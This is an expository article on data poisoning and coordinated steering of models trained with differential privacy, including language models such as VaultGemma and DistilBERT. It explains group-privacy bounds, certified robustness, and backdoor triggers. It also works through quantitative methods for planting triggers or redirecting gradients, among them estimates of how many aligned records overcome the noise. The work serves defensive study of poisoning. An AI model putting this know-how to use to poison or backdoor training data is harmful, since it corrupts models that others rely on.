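# Can Coordinated Contributors Steer a Model Trained with Differential Privacy?

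## What differential privacy limits and what coordinated steering means

A randomized computation on people's data satisfies differential privacy (DP) if adding, removing or changing one unit of data barely changes the probability of any result. Companies and researchers train machine-learning models this way on sensitive text, images and records so that nobody can tell from the finished model whether a particular person's data was used. This also gives any one contributor very little influence over the model. The guarantee tightly limits how far a few contributors acting together can steer the model, but the limit weakens as their number grows. In experiments, private training sometimes prevents steering even by groups too large for the guarantee to constrain.

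Data poisoning means choosing or altering training data to change what a model learns. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proves a limit on what a poisoner can achieve by altering a fixed number of items, and this limit loosens as the number rises. The paper also presents attacks, which worked once they could alter enough items but achieved less than the proof allows. It leaves the reason for this gap open. Differentially private training may protect better than the proof implies, or stronger attacks may exist.

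### The guarantee

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, describes DP as a promise to the person whose data a study uses: taking part will make essentially no difference to you, good or bad, whatever else anyone knows about you. The formal version compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

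Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from random choices made during training, and S can be any set of models: every model that recommends a certain brand of car, or every model that ranks politeness above honesty. Because S can be any set, a definition written for privacy is also relevant to steering. Epsilon (ε) bounds the ratio by which one record can change the probability of such an outcome, and delta (δ) is a small additive allowance. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes δ as the probability that the plain ε guarantee breaks, preferably smaller than one divided by the number of records.

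Suppose δ is negligible. At ε = 1, an outcome that had a 1% chance before one record changed must have a chance between about 0.37% and 2.7% afterwards, since the probability can rise or fall by at most a factor of e, or about 2.718. At ε = 2, the upper limit is about 7.4%. At ε = 8, it is close to 100%, so the formal guarantee is very weak even for one record. Budgets of that size are common in experiments on language models.

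An honest person's record keeps its full differential privacy protection even when an adversary controls some or even all of the other training data. Abadi and colleagues allow for such an adversary and note that crowdsourced data can't always rule one out. The limit on how much conspirators can change the model together is looser, because the ε in the formula grows to kε when k records change at once.

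### One step of private training

Ordinary neural-network training repeats a simple step. It takes a batch of examples, computes for each one a gradient (the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would most increase its error on that example), and moves the parameters the opposite way along the average. DP-SGD, the standard private algorithm, alters that step. In the version of Abadi and colleagues it runs as follows:

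1. Draw a random batch of about L examples and compute the gradient gᵢ of each example separately.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is.
3. Add the clipped gradients together.
4. Add Gaussian noise to the sum, with standard deviation σC in every coordinate.
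5. Divide by L, multiply by the learning rate η and subtract the result from the parameters.

Clipping has to come before the noise because, without a cap, a single odd example could produce a gradient of any size, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Clipping caps the length of each example's gradient at C, so adding or removing one example moves the sum by at most C, and noise in proportion to C can hide that change. Clipping doesn't change a gradient's direction, and a group whose gradients all point the same way can exploit that.

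Each training step gives up some privacy, and a procedure called the privacy accountant adds up the loss over the whole run. In one example from Abadi and colleagues, where each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4 and training lasts 10,000 steps, the total is ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 0.00001. An older, looser accounting method gives about 9.34 for the same run. A stated ε is therefore an upper bound that depends partly on the quality of the analysis, which is one reason a model with a weak stated guarantee is not necessarily easy to steer.

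VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP, is a larger-scale example of the algorithm. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives an expected batch of about 518,000 text sequences, 100,000 steps and a σ of about 0.61, for a total of ε ≤ 2. With σ that low, the noise along any one direction is typically smaller than the largest push a single sequence can give. Random sampling provides much of the remaining privacy protection. The dataset holds 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would fill nearly 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so an average sequence would enter only about four of the 100,000 batches.

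### What counts as one

So far, "one record" has stood for whatever the guarantee protects, which is called the privacy unit. A stated ε is hard to interpret without knowing the privacy unit. The two datasets in the formula differ by one record under record-level DP, and by everything one person supplied under user-level DP. If each person supplies a single record, the two guarantees are the same.

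People seldom contribute equal numbers of records. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used about 240,000 training emails from employees of the energy company Enron and treated each sender as a person to protect. The median sender had written 2 of the emails and the most prolific had written 5,049. Record-level DP gives the median sender nearly the full guarantee, but gives the most prolific sender only the much weaker guarantee that applies to a group of 5,049 records. The most prolific sender also has more opportunity to steer the model, because each email contributes its own separately clipped gradient.

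Chua and colleagues compare two main ways to protect users equally. A developer can keep at most k records from each person and add enough noise to cover k records at once. It can also sample people instead of records, average the gradients from several of each sampled person's records, and clip that average to length C. The second method puts the same limit on each person's effect on a training step, whether they have one email or thousands.

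VaultGemma's privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, counted after Google had sampled and packed the text. A long document can fill several sequences, and several short ones can share one. The sampling could draw the same document up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units. An author whose long essay entered the mixture several times would therefore have held many units without intending to coordinate anything. In *VaultGemma*, Google's public announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) call the sequence a natural choice for such a mixture and add that user-level DP would be better where data map clearly onto users.

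### Why a coordinated message can pass

DP hides whether an individual took part, but it is designed to preserve what the data as a whole show, since a study would be pointless without such findings. Dwork illustrates this with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms Mary, though it may also persuade her to quit. Her premiums would have risen even if she had stayed out of the study, because the finding did not depend on her record.

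For a language model, the equivalent of a finding is information that appears in many training records. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not know a fact that occurred in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences relate to. A coordinated group can exploit this by spreading one message over many records, so that it statistically resembles common knowledge. Clipping and noise work the same way whether a thousand people noticed the same thing independently or agreed in advance to write it.

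Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how common a fact must be for a private model to learn it in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, although they studied factual accuracy, not manipulation. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI topics, chosen to cover products and models too recent to appear in GPT-J's original training data. They included overlapping articles, such as separate pages for the company DeepSeek and its chatbot, because a private model could hardly learn a fact confined to one record. They then had each fine-tuned model write articles on the same topics and measured what share of its claims the real articles supported.

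The share was 32.9% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without privacy raised it to 37.7%, while fine-tuning at ε = 16 raised it only to 33.8%. At ε = 8 it was 31.6%, slightly below the starting point, though the difference may be statistical noise. The researchers also varied how often a fact appeared and found that a private model learned it only if it recurred several times. Under stricter budgets, even the much higher frequencies they tried were not enough.

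At ε = 8, the formula permits almost any change from a single record, but in practice the model seems to have learned almost nothing about these topics from the articles. So the noise can keep a model from learning modestly repeated content even when the privacy budget is far too large for the guarantee to ensure this. Ordinary encyclopedia articles are a weak test, though, because they weren't written to be as easy as possible for a noisy algorithm to learn from. A group that designed its text for that purpose might need fewer copies.

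### Who coordinates, and towards what

Contributors can coordinate without hostile intent. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithmic collective action, in which users, citizens or workers agree to change the data they share so that a company's model treats them better. In its running example, job applicants all insert the same formatting tag in their résumés, hoping that an automated profiling system will learn to connect the tag with a sought-after skill, such as Python programming. Crowd workers whom companies pay for training data could also agree on what to write or how to rate.

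A single actor can also imitate a crowd by operating many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) models this for private surveys, where one attacker adds a chosen number of fake users to inflate the estimated popularity of certain items. The mathematics of DP is the same for applicants, crowd workers and fake accounts, but they differ in how hard it is to add each extra unit. User-level DP is therefore a real obstacle to one prolific person but a much smaller one to somebody who can easily open accounts.

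These groups may want to steer the model in different ways. The narrowest aim is a triggered behaviour, where the model acts as the group wishes when the input contains a chosen signal and normally otherwise. This is usually called a backdoor when the purpose is hostile. A group might instead want the model to give a particular false claim whenever somebody asks about the subject, with no signal needed. The broadest aim is a general shift in opinions or priorities, so that the model's answers balance, say, privacy against public safety differently across thousands of questions that no member of the group wrote.

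The difference between a trigger and a general shift matters for interpreting the work of Solanki and colleagues, because their theory could apply to either but their experiments test only triggers. In the theory, a group succeeds by bringing the model's parameters close to those of a target model it chooses, which could in principle embody anything, including different values. Solanki and colleagues judge it infeasible to identify one such set of parameters for large networks, so in their experiments they plant a signal in every test input and count how often the model returns the group's chosen label. In the résumé experiment, the signal was a rarely used dash character inserted every 20 words. Under stricter privacy, the group had to control a larger share of the data to reach near-perfect success, for images and bank records as well as résumés. This is solid evidence about triggers, but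 it doesn't measure a general shift in opinions or priorities. For the résumés and one of the image datasets, Solanki and colleagues also report that the models became less accurate at their ordinary task under stricter privacy, but accuracy at labelling résumés or pictures doesn't measure such a shift either.

Success at planting a trigger is poor evidence that a group could shift a model's general opinions, and the reverse is also true. A trigger such as an odd dash is rare in the honest data, so little there contradicts the link the group wants the model to learn. Opinions on privacy or public safety appear throughout the training text, so a group that wants to shift them has to outweigh everyone else who wrote on the subject. This suggests that a general shift should take more people. But it might take fewer, since a broad shift may need only a slight push on a tendency the model already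 has, whereas a trigger requires a new and reliable response. Settling this would require comparing a model trained with the group's data to one trained without it, on a wide range of ordinary questions about values.

Most experiments on private training measure triggered behaviour or something close to it, such as wrong labels on chosen inputs. One reason is that a trigger gives a clean score, the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attackers wanted. Another is that much of the research grew out of work on image classifiers and other small predictive models, which have labels to corrupt but nothing one would call values. Solanki and colleagues leave open whether a group would do best to target a model's initial training data, the data for later fine-tuning, or the human preference judgements that developers use to shape its behaviour afterwards.

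## What the mathematics guarantees against a group

Differential privacy limits what a group can do through any training data it targets, provided the training on that data is private. This limit, called group privacy, depends only on ε, δ, the number of records the group controls and how likely the behaviour would be without those records. It holds whatever records the members choose. But it loosens exponentially with the number of records, so it rules out very little for a group that controls many more than 1/ε of them.

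### Changing one record at a time

Suppose a group controls k records. Let D₀ be the clean dataset, D₁ the dataset after the group has changed one record, and so on up to Dₖ. Write p₀, p₁, …, pₖ for the probability that training on each dataset produces a model with the behaviour the group wants. Each dataset differs from the next in a single record, so the ordinary guarantee applies at every step:

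p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ

p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀ + δ(1 + e^ε)

Each further step multiplies everything so far by e^ε and adds another δ. After k steps the result is

pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

So ε has grown to kε, and δ has grown almost as fast as the main term.

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a behaviour that has a 1% chance in the clean model, the limit on that chance is 2.7% after one poisoned record, 7.4% after two, 20% after three and 55% after four. After five, the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit. Applying the same argument to the opposite event, that the model lacks the behaviour, still gives a little protection. That event starts at 99% and must keep a chance of at least 0.7% after five records. At thirteen records the δ term alone exceeds 1, and this protection disappears too.

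The number of records needed also depends on the starting probability. If δ were zero, raising a probability from p₀ to q would take at least (1/ε) · ln(q/p₀) records, where ln is the natural logarithm. At ε = 1, going from 1% to 50% would take at least 4 records, and going from one in a billion to 50% would take at least 21. A positive δ removes much of that extra protection for rare behaviours. At δ = 0.00001, the formula allows a 50% chance after 12 records, no matter how rare the behaviour was initially.

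Under user-level DP, k counts people or accounts instead of records.

### What a group can gain on average

Many goals are matters of degree rather than behaviours that a model either has or lacks, and Ma and colleagues extend the argument to any goal that an attacker can score. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the learning algorithm, but not the random noise that will be used in training, and may alter, add or delete up to k items. A cost function assigns every possible model a number, which is lower for models closer to what the attacker wants. The cost might be the squared distance between the model's parameters and those of a target model, or the model's error on test items that the attacker has labelled. The theorem also covers a case that Ma and colleagues do not discuss, in which the cost is the gap between the model's answers to a thousand questions about values and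 the answers a group prefers.

Let J be the expected cost, averaged over the randomness of training. If δ is zero and the cost is never negative, then

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean).

The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative quantity equals the integral, over all thresholds a ≥ 0, of the probability that the quantity exceeds a. Under differential privacy, changing one record can shrink the probability that the cost exceeds a by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever the value of a. The average cost therefore shrinks by at most the same factor, and changing k records shrinks it by at most a factor of e^(kε).

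Cutting the expected cost by a factor of τ therefore takes at least (1/ε) · ln τ records, rounded up. A tenfold cut takes at least 3 records at ε = 1 and at least 24 at ε = 0.1. No number of records can reduce the cost to zero.

The result for positive δ is weaker, and it is the one that applies to DP-SGD, because Gaussian noise always leaves some δ. Ma and colleagues now have to assume that the cost has a maximum, C̄. The lower limit becomes

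e^(−kε) · (J(clean) + B) − B, where B = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1),

or zero if that expression is negative. Subtracting B lets the limit reach zero for a finite group. If the clean cost is 99% of the maximum and δ is 0.00001, that happens at 13 records for ε = 1 and at 93 for ε = 0.1.

Economists use the same inequality in mechanism design, the study of rules, such as those of an auction, that should work even when participants act strategically. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) considers a seller who can copy a digital good for free and must set one price from the bids. A single bidder can sometimes change the most profitable price dramatically, and so has a reason to lie. The paper proposes that the seller instead draw the price at random, strongly favoring prices that would earn more, in a way that satisfies differential privacy. No bidder can then shift the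 distribution of prices by much.

Avigad (2008), in lecture slides also titled *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, states the resulting theorems. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, lying raises one participant's expected payoff by at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.105 at ε = 0.1. A coalition of t participants can multiply its combined expected payoff by at most e^(tε). Side payments make no difference, because the limit already applies to the sum of the members' payoffs. A sponsor who pays contributors to cooperate therefore faces the same limit as a group of volunteers of the same size.

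McSherry and Talwar call such mechanisms "automatically resilient to coalitions", but the resilience weakens exponentially as the group grows. At ε = 0.1, the limit on the group's influence is a factor of 2.7 for ten colluding participants and 148 for fifty. Repetition also weakens it, because the ε values of successive runs add up. If a developer trains ten models in turn on data from the same people, each at ε = 0.1, the limit on one person's influence over the whole series is the same as for a single run at ε = 1. For a group, ε is multiplied by both the number of members and the number of runs.

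### Certifying a number of hostile users

These limits concern probabilities and averages over possible models. A developer may want something more concrete, such as a proof that three hostile users can't change how the system classifies a particular image. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives such proofs, called certificates, from group privacy. In federated learning, users' devices train on their own data and send only the model changes to a server, which combines them. Here the server clips and adds noise as in DP-SGD, but it clips each user's whole update instead of each record's gradient. A hostile user can send any update, even one scaled up fifty times, but clipping cuts it back to the same maximum length.

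The certificate applies to the average prediction over many possible training runs. For a given input, let F_A be the average confidence in the top class after clean training and F_B the average confidence in the runner-up. One hostile user can lower the first to no less than e^(−ε)(F_A − δ) and raise the second to no more than e^ε · F_B + δ. The top class must stay on top if the lowest possible value of the first is still above the highest possible value of the second, which rearranges to

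F_A > e^(2ε) · F_B + (1 + e^ε)δ.

For several hostile users, Xie and colleagues substitute the group versions of ε and δ and solve for the size of the group. The prediction provably stays the same for any number of hostile users below

K = (1/2ε) · ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

The 2 is there because a group can push the top class down and the runner-up up at the same time.

In one experiment, Xie and colleagues divided images of handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, among 200 simulated users, with δ = 0.0029. At ε ≈ 0.63, an image with average confidences of 99% and 1% has K ≈ 3.4, so its label is safe from three hostile users. Even complete certainty would raise K only to about 4.5, because δ is so large. In the experiment, labels were guaranteed against at most about four hostile users, or 2% of the total, and the models classified 97% of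 clean images correctly. That maximum applies to the images with the widest margins, and other images lose their certificate with fewer hostile users.

The number of users certified peaked at an intermediate ε: about 0.63 for the digits, 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds and 0.22 for judging the sentiment of tweets from 805 accounts. Stricter privacy (a smaller ε) tightens the limit, but the extra noise also makes the model less confident, which narrows the gap between F_A and F_B.

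The choice of privacy unit made a large difference. At ε ≈ 0.4 on the digits, user-level DP certified against up to about five hostile users, who by the paper's count could hold about 1,250 poisoned images, while DP for individual images certified against up to about 12 poisoned images. The comparison is rough because the image-level system had 10 users instead of 200. The figure of five also seems inconsistent with the maximum of four at ε ≈ 0.63, though both are very small groups.

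These certificates also require many training runs. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate the average confidences, and every run uses the private data again and adds to the total privacy loss. A company that trains one large language model has no such average to certify. The mathematics still limits the probability that a group's data leads to a steered model, but it can't show that the one model the company released is unaffected.

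### Better accounting protects against larger groups

The guarantee in the ε = 1 example collapses quickly in large part because the group formula uses only one (ε, δ) pair to describe the training procedure. Any private procedure satisfies a curve of such pairs, with a smaller δ at every larger ε.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) replaces the pair with one number, μ. A procedure has this guarantee if detecting a change in one record is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie μ standard deviations apart. For a group of k records, μ becomes kμ. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025), which concerns official statistics on businesses, writes the same rule for the probability of an event:

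Φ⁻¹(pₖ) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p₀) + kμ.

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 1% becomes about −2.33 and 50% becomes 0. A procedure with μ ≈ 0.268 satisfies ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001, the same values as in the earlier example. The table gives the highest chance to which a group could raise a behaviour that starts at 1%.

| Records changed | Limit from ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 | Limit from μ = 0.268 |
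|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 55% | 10% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 16% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 64% |
| 13 | none | 88% |

Both columns can describe the same training run. Some analyses state their guarantee in zero-concentrated DP instead. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that converting such a guarantee to μ before extending it to a group gives a better limit than converting it afterwards.

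Better accounting can tighten the limit only so far, because a group can reach it in the simplest case. Suppose a procedure adds up clipped records, adds Gaussian noise and publishes the total. If k records all push in the same direction at full length, the total moves by k times the clipping length, and the chance that it passes a given threshold rises exactly as far as the μ formula allows. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) proves that Gaussian noise also attains the group limit exactly under zero-concentrated DP, so no tighter limit can hold for every procedure.

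DP-SGD repeats such a noisy sum many times, but each batch contains only a random selection of the group's records. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) uses this by treating the group's effect on the sum in each step as proportional to the number of its records in the batch. If batches hold 1% of the data, a group with 100 records has one in the batch on average, and five or more in only about 0.3% of steps. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) uses this analysis to compute tight group guarantees. The method also avoids computing ε at the extremely small values of δ that the generic formula requires, where numerical errors become a problem.

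*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) turns this kind of accounting into certificates for individual predictions. It works with the privacy profile, which is the full curve giving the smallest valid δ for each ε. Let p₁ be a lower estimate of the top class's probability and p₂ an upper estimate of the runner-up's. The prediction is safe if

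max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the lowest probability to which the group could push the top class. The second is the lowest probability to which it could push all classes other than the runner-up, taken together. If the two terms add up to more than 1, the top class must still be ahead. Xie and colleagues use one ε throughout, whereas this test uses the most favourable point on the curve for each term. For an attacker who can add or remove R records, each mix of additions and removals is a separate case, and the prediction must pass in all R + 1 cases.

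The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers took an image classifier already trained on public photographs and trained it further with DP-SGD for eight passes through the data, with a noise multiplier of 3 and batches of 128. On both datasets, the new method certified more predictions than the earlier accounting did. At these settings, the sampled noisy steps behave almost like plain Gaussian noise. A rough calculation on that basis shows that the label of an MNIST image with probabilities of 99% and 1% is safe against about 53 changed records out of 60,000. For CIFAR-10 the number is about 48 out of 50,000. The formula of Xie and colleagues gives 16 for the same MNIST run at δ = 0.00001, and about 28 with the most favourable δ. Better accounting can therefore double or triple the size of the group, but the group is still less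 than 0.1% of the training data.

The paper also corrects an earlier certificate by Liu and colleagues, which assumed that a group of records could influence the model no more than a single record could. Clipping limits each record separately, so r records together can have up to r times the influence of one. In the corrected analysis, the noise is effectively r times weaker against the group.

Backdoors are harder to guard against because the attacker changes the test input as well as the training data. The certificate of Xie and colleagues covers a trigger the defender already knows. The defender adds the trigger to a test image and checks that cleanly trained models classify the result with enough confidence. *Provable Robustness* also covers small unknown triggers. Its method adds random noise to each test image as well as to the training steps, and the analysis combines the two privacy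 profiles. The certificate holds against any attacker who changes up to R training records and alters the test image by no more than a set distance. A conspicuous sticker would usually exceed that distance. A text trigger, such as an odd dash every 20 words, is even harder to cover because the method measures changes in pixel values, which have no direct equivalent in text.

### An exhausted guarantee is not a successful attack

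The group formula guarantees that an attack will have little or no effect only when kε is small. When kε is large, the formula's upper limit on the probability of a behaviour can reach 100%, and the actual probability could then still be 1% or could have risen to 100%.

Changing the accounting method can move a group from one situation to the other. In the training run that Abadi and colleagues analysed, switching from the older method to the newer one lowers kε for five coordinated records from about 47 to about 6, without any change to the model or the attack.

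A procedure can also be provably hard to steer while offering very little privacy. Deep Partition Aggregation, which *Provable Robustness* uses as a comparison, divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. With 100 parts and a unanimous vote, changing 49 records can't overturn the result, because each record affects only one model. The paper's privacy analysis treats the method as drawing one of the 100 parts at random, so changing a single record gives δ = 0.01. For a dataset of 60,000 records, that is about 600 times the preferred upper limit for δ.

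Xie and colleagues give upper and lower limits on the attackers' expected cost. The upper limit is never lower than the cost with clean data, so it allows for attackers who achieve nothing or whose efforts backfire. It therefore does not give the minimum impact of k attackers, although they interpret it that way. In their experiments, the cost under actual attacks was close to the lower limit when there were few attackers, but not when there were many. The gap could mean that better attacks exist or that a tighter limit can be proved.

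In a noisy sum, a group that exhausts the guarantee can get the result it wants simply by pushing in one direction. A neural network, however, passes each contribution through thousands of training steps, and the behaviour a group wants may not correspond to any fixed direction in which its records can push. Only an analysis of the particular training process, or an experiment, can show how much of the influence that the guarantee permits is available to a group in practice.

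Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are corrupt, offers one way to prove more. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) credits Dwork and Lei with first noticing, in 2009, that private algorithms are also robust. It proves that for estimating a small number of quantities, the best accuracy possible under ε-DP is essentially the same as when an adversary corrupts 1/ε samples (ten at ε = 0.1). This is the group size k at which kε equals 1.

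Some private procedures withstand far more corruption. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) shows how to convert robust estimators into private ones. Its private estimators for the mean and covariance of bell-curve data in many dimensions also tolerate a nearly optimal fraction of corrupted samples, which can amount to thousands of records in a large dataset. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses this conversion to build private algorithms. It also uses the reverse conversion, from privacy to robustness, to prove limits on what such algorithms can compute efficiently.

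*Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) explains what it takes for group privacy to protect against so many corrupt records. If a procedure fails on clean data with probability β and δ is zero, it fails with probability at most e^(kε) · β after k corruptions. With 10,000 records, 1% of them corrupt and ε = 1, β would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to keep that bound under 1. Statisticians can sometimes prove failure rates that low when they assume that the honest data follow a known distribution. For a neural network, developers would have to estimate the rate by training it repeatedly, and even 1,000 runs without a failure would show only that β is probably below about 0.3%. At ε = 1, a failure rate of 0.3% keeps the bound under 1 for at most five corrupt records.

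## How an organized group moves a model despite clipping and noise

Clipping limits the length of each contribution and noise obscures the total, but neither stops contributions from adding up. If a group's members all push the model in one direction, their combined push grows in proportion to the number of members and to the number of training steps. Noise from different steps partly cancels, so the total noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

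### Ten records against the noise

Suppose a group controls k records, and each record has a probability q of entering any given batch. Suppose also that every gradient from the group has the full clipped length C and points in the same direction. The group then adds kqC to the sum of gradients in an average step, and kqTC over T steps. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σC in each step. Because the noise is independent from step to step, its total over T steps has a standard deviation of σC√T. The group's push, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is therefore

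kqTC / (σC√T) = kq√T / σ.

With q = 0.01, T = 2,000 and σ = 1, a single record appears in about 20 batches and pushes the sum by 20C in total, which noise of about 45C easily hides. Ten records push it by 200C against the same noise. In this toy calculation, the ratio of push to noise is therefore about 0.45 for one record and 4.5 for ten.

If the model acquires some behaviour whenever the total passes two standard deviations, noise alone would produce it in 2.3% of training runs. One record would raise that to 6%, and ten to more than 99%. With these settings, ε is roughly 2.5, so group privacy gives no useful protection against ten records.

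The toy case favours the group in several ways. Members choose text or images, not gradients, and two examples written for the same purpose rarely produce gradients in exactly the same direction. If each member's gradient is 60 degrees off the intended direction, each record contributes half as much in that direction. Gradients also shrink as the model learns what the group is teaching it, though by then the group has largely succeeded. The toy case also leaves out honest records that push the other way.

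A shift in the parameters changes the model's behaviour only if its outputs are sensitive enough to the group's direction for a small, consistent push to matter amid the noise. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million parameters, and the noise moves all of them. In the toy case, the noise across all those directions would have a total length of about 150,000C, compared with 200C from the ten records.

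### A group's number and its share

The group's effect relative to the noise depends on how many records it contributes. The size of the dataset enters the toy formula only through q, the chance that a record enters a batch. With VaultGemma's published settings, each sequence contributes about 0.02 standard deviations, so about 240 perfectly aligned sequences out of nearly 13 billion would reach five standard deviations.

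Against honest data, what counts is the group's share. Suppose the average honest record pushes against the group's direction with a fraction b of the full length C. In a dataset of n records, the honest push over the whole run is (n − k)bqTC. The group outweighs it if k is greater than (n − k)b. Writing α for the group's share, k/n, the condition is

α / (1 − α) > b.

The batch size, the number of steps and the noise no longer appear in the formula. If b is 1%, the group needs just under 1% of the data, which is about 500 records out of 50,000 or 50,000 out of 5 million.

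For a rare mark, b may be close to zero, but for a contested opinion it could be large. So the main obstacle is probably noise when a group tries to plant a trigger in a small dataset, and honest data when it tries to shift a model's general opinions in a very large one.

### Collective action without privacy

Solanki and colleagues adapted a theory of ordinary training to private training. The theory comes from *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023), which considers a company that trains on data in which a share α comes from the group and the rest from everyone else. The critical mass is the smallest α that lets some strategy reach a chosen level of success.

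In the simplest strategy, members plant a signal. Each one adds a distinctive mark to their example and changes its label to the one the group wants. The group succeeds on a new example if the model gives it that label once somebody adds the mark. Let ξ be the share of honest data that already looks like marked data. For a classifier that always makes the best possible prediction, *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the result in a simplified form:

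success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ.

This is because such a classifier compares how often each marked example occurs with the group's label and with other labels. The group can fail only on marked examples for which honest data outweigh its own, and there are few of these when the mark is rare in honest data. If one honest example in 10,000 looks marked, a group with 0.1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time, and one with 1% succeeds at least 99% of the time.

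This result assumes no noise and unlimited data, so only the group's share matters. The full version by Hardt and colleagues also allows for an imperfect classifier that acts as if its label probabilities were off by up to s. In the worst case, this multiplies the term subtracted from 1 by 1/(1 − 2s). At s = 0.4, the guarantee for the group with 0.1% of the data falls from 90% to about 50%. Clipping and noise usually make a model fit its data less well, which is one way private training could weaken a group, regardless of the privacy guarantee.

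Hardt and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 25,000 freelancers' résumés to predict which of ten IT skills each person had. When an organized group could change both text and labels, it consistently controlled the predictions with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. The group was less successful when the model was trained for fewer passes through the data.

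People can usually edit their own résumé more easily than the label a company attaches to it. In a harder version, members whose résumés already had the desired label inserted the mark and changed nothing else. They needed about 10% of the résumés with that label (1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill) to make the model add the skill to its list of predictions, and it still did not reliably rank the skill first. Getting it ranked first became much easier when the researchers randomized some of the labels, because résumés from outside the group then gave the model weaker evidence for other answers.

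### Steering towards a chosen model

A more ambitious group might want a particular set of parameters, θ*, and not just one response to a mark. At each step it looks at the current parameters, θ, and supplies data whose average gradient is

g′ = −((1 − α)/α) · g₀ + ρ(θ − θ*),

where g₀ is the average gradient of the honest data and ρ is a positive number that sets the pace. The first term cancels the honest data, and the second moves the model towards the target. Solanki and colleagues call this the gradient-redirecting strategy.

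The group needs long gradients mainly to cancel the honest data. If it has 1% of the data, its average gradient must be 99 times as long as the honest average just to stop the honest data from moving the model. In ordinary training, an unusual example can have a very long gradient. Clipping limits each gradient's length to C, so a 1% group can use the strategy only where the average of the clipped honest gradients is shorter than about C/99. This is the same condition on the group's share as before.

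Hardt and colleagues prove that a group can reach any target if it can carry out the strategy at every point on the straight line from the starting model to θ*, which requires the honest gradients along that line to be small. A target that the honest data almost support is therefore easy to reach. This may matter for opinions, because a model could perhaps change its emphasis on many questions while predicting the honest text nearly as well as before, though nobody in this line of work has tested that. The group must also see the model and choose new data at every step. Some federated systems allow this, but a company that collects its dataset once does not.

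### Adding clipping and noise to the theorem

Solanki and colleagues extend the result to DP-SGD. Their guarantee of success is an upper limit on the distance between the final model and θ*. With high probability,

distance after T steps ≤ (1 − ηB)^T · D + (σC/L) · ([1 − (1 − ηB)^T]/B) · Δ.

D is the starting distance, η is the learning rate, and L is the size of the smallest batch. B measures how strongly the group pulls the model, and it grows with the group's share of the data and the length of the clipped gradients.

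The term containing D describes how the distance to the group's target shrinks. If ηB is 0.001, about 13.5% of the original distance remains after 2,000 steps. If the group's pull doubles, about 1.8% remains.

The rest is a privacy penalty proportional to the noise multiplier σ. The factor Δ is slightly more than the square root of the number of parameters, because noise enters every direction, not only the one the group cares about. The factor in square brackets divided by B describes how noise builds up over the run, and it shrinks as the group's pull strengthens. A larger group therefore benefits from both faster contraction and a smaller penalty.

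Raising the clipping threshold C lets the group's gradients keep more of their length, which strengthens the group's pull on the model, but it also increases the noise. If every gradient is longer than C, the two effects cancel, just as C cancelled out of the toy formula. Once C exceeds the length of nearly all the gradients, raising it further adds only noise.

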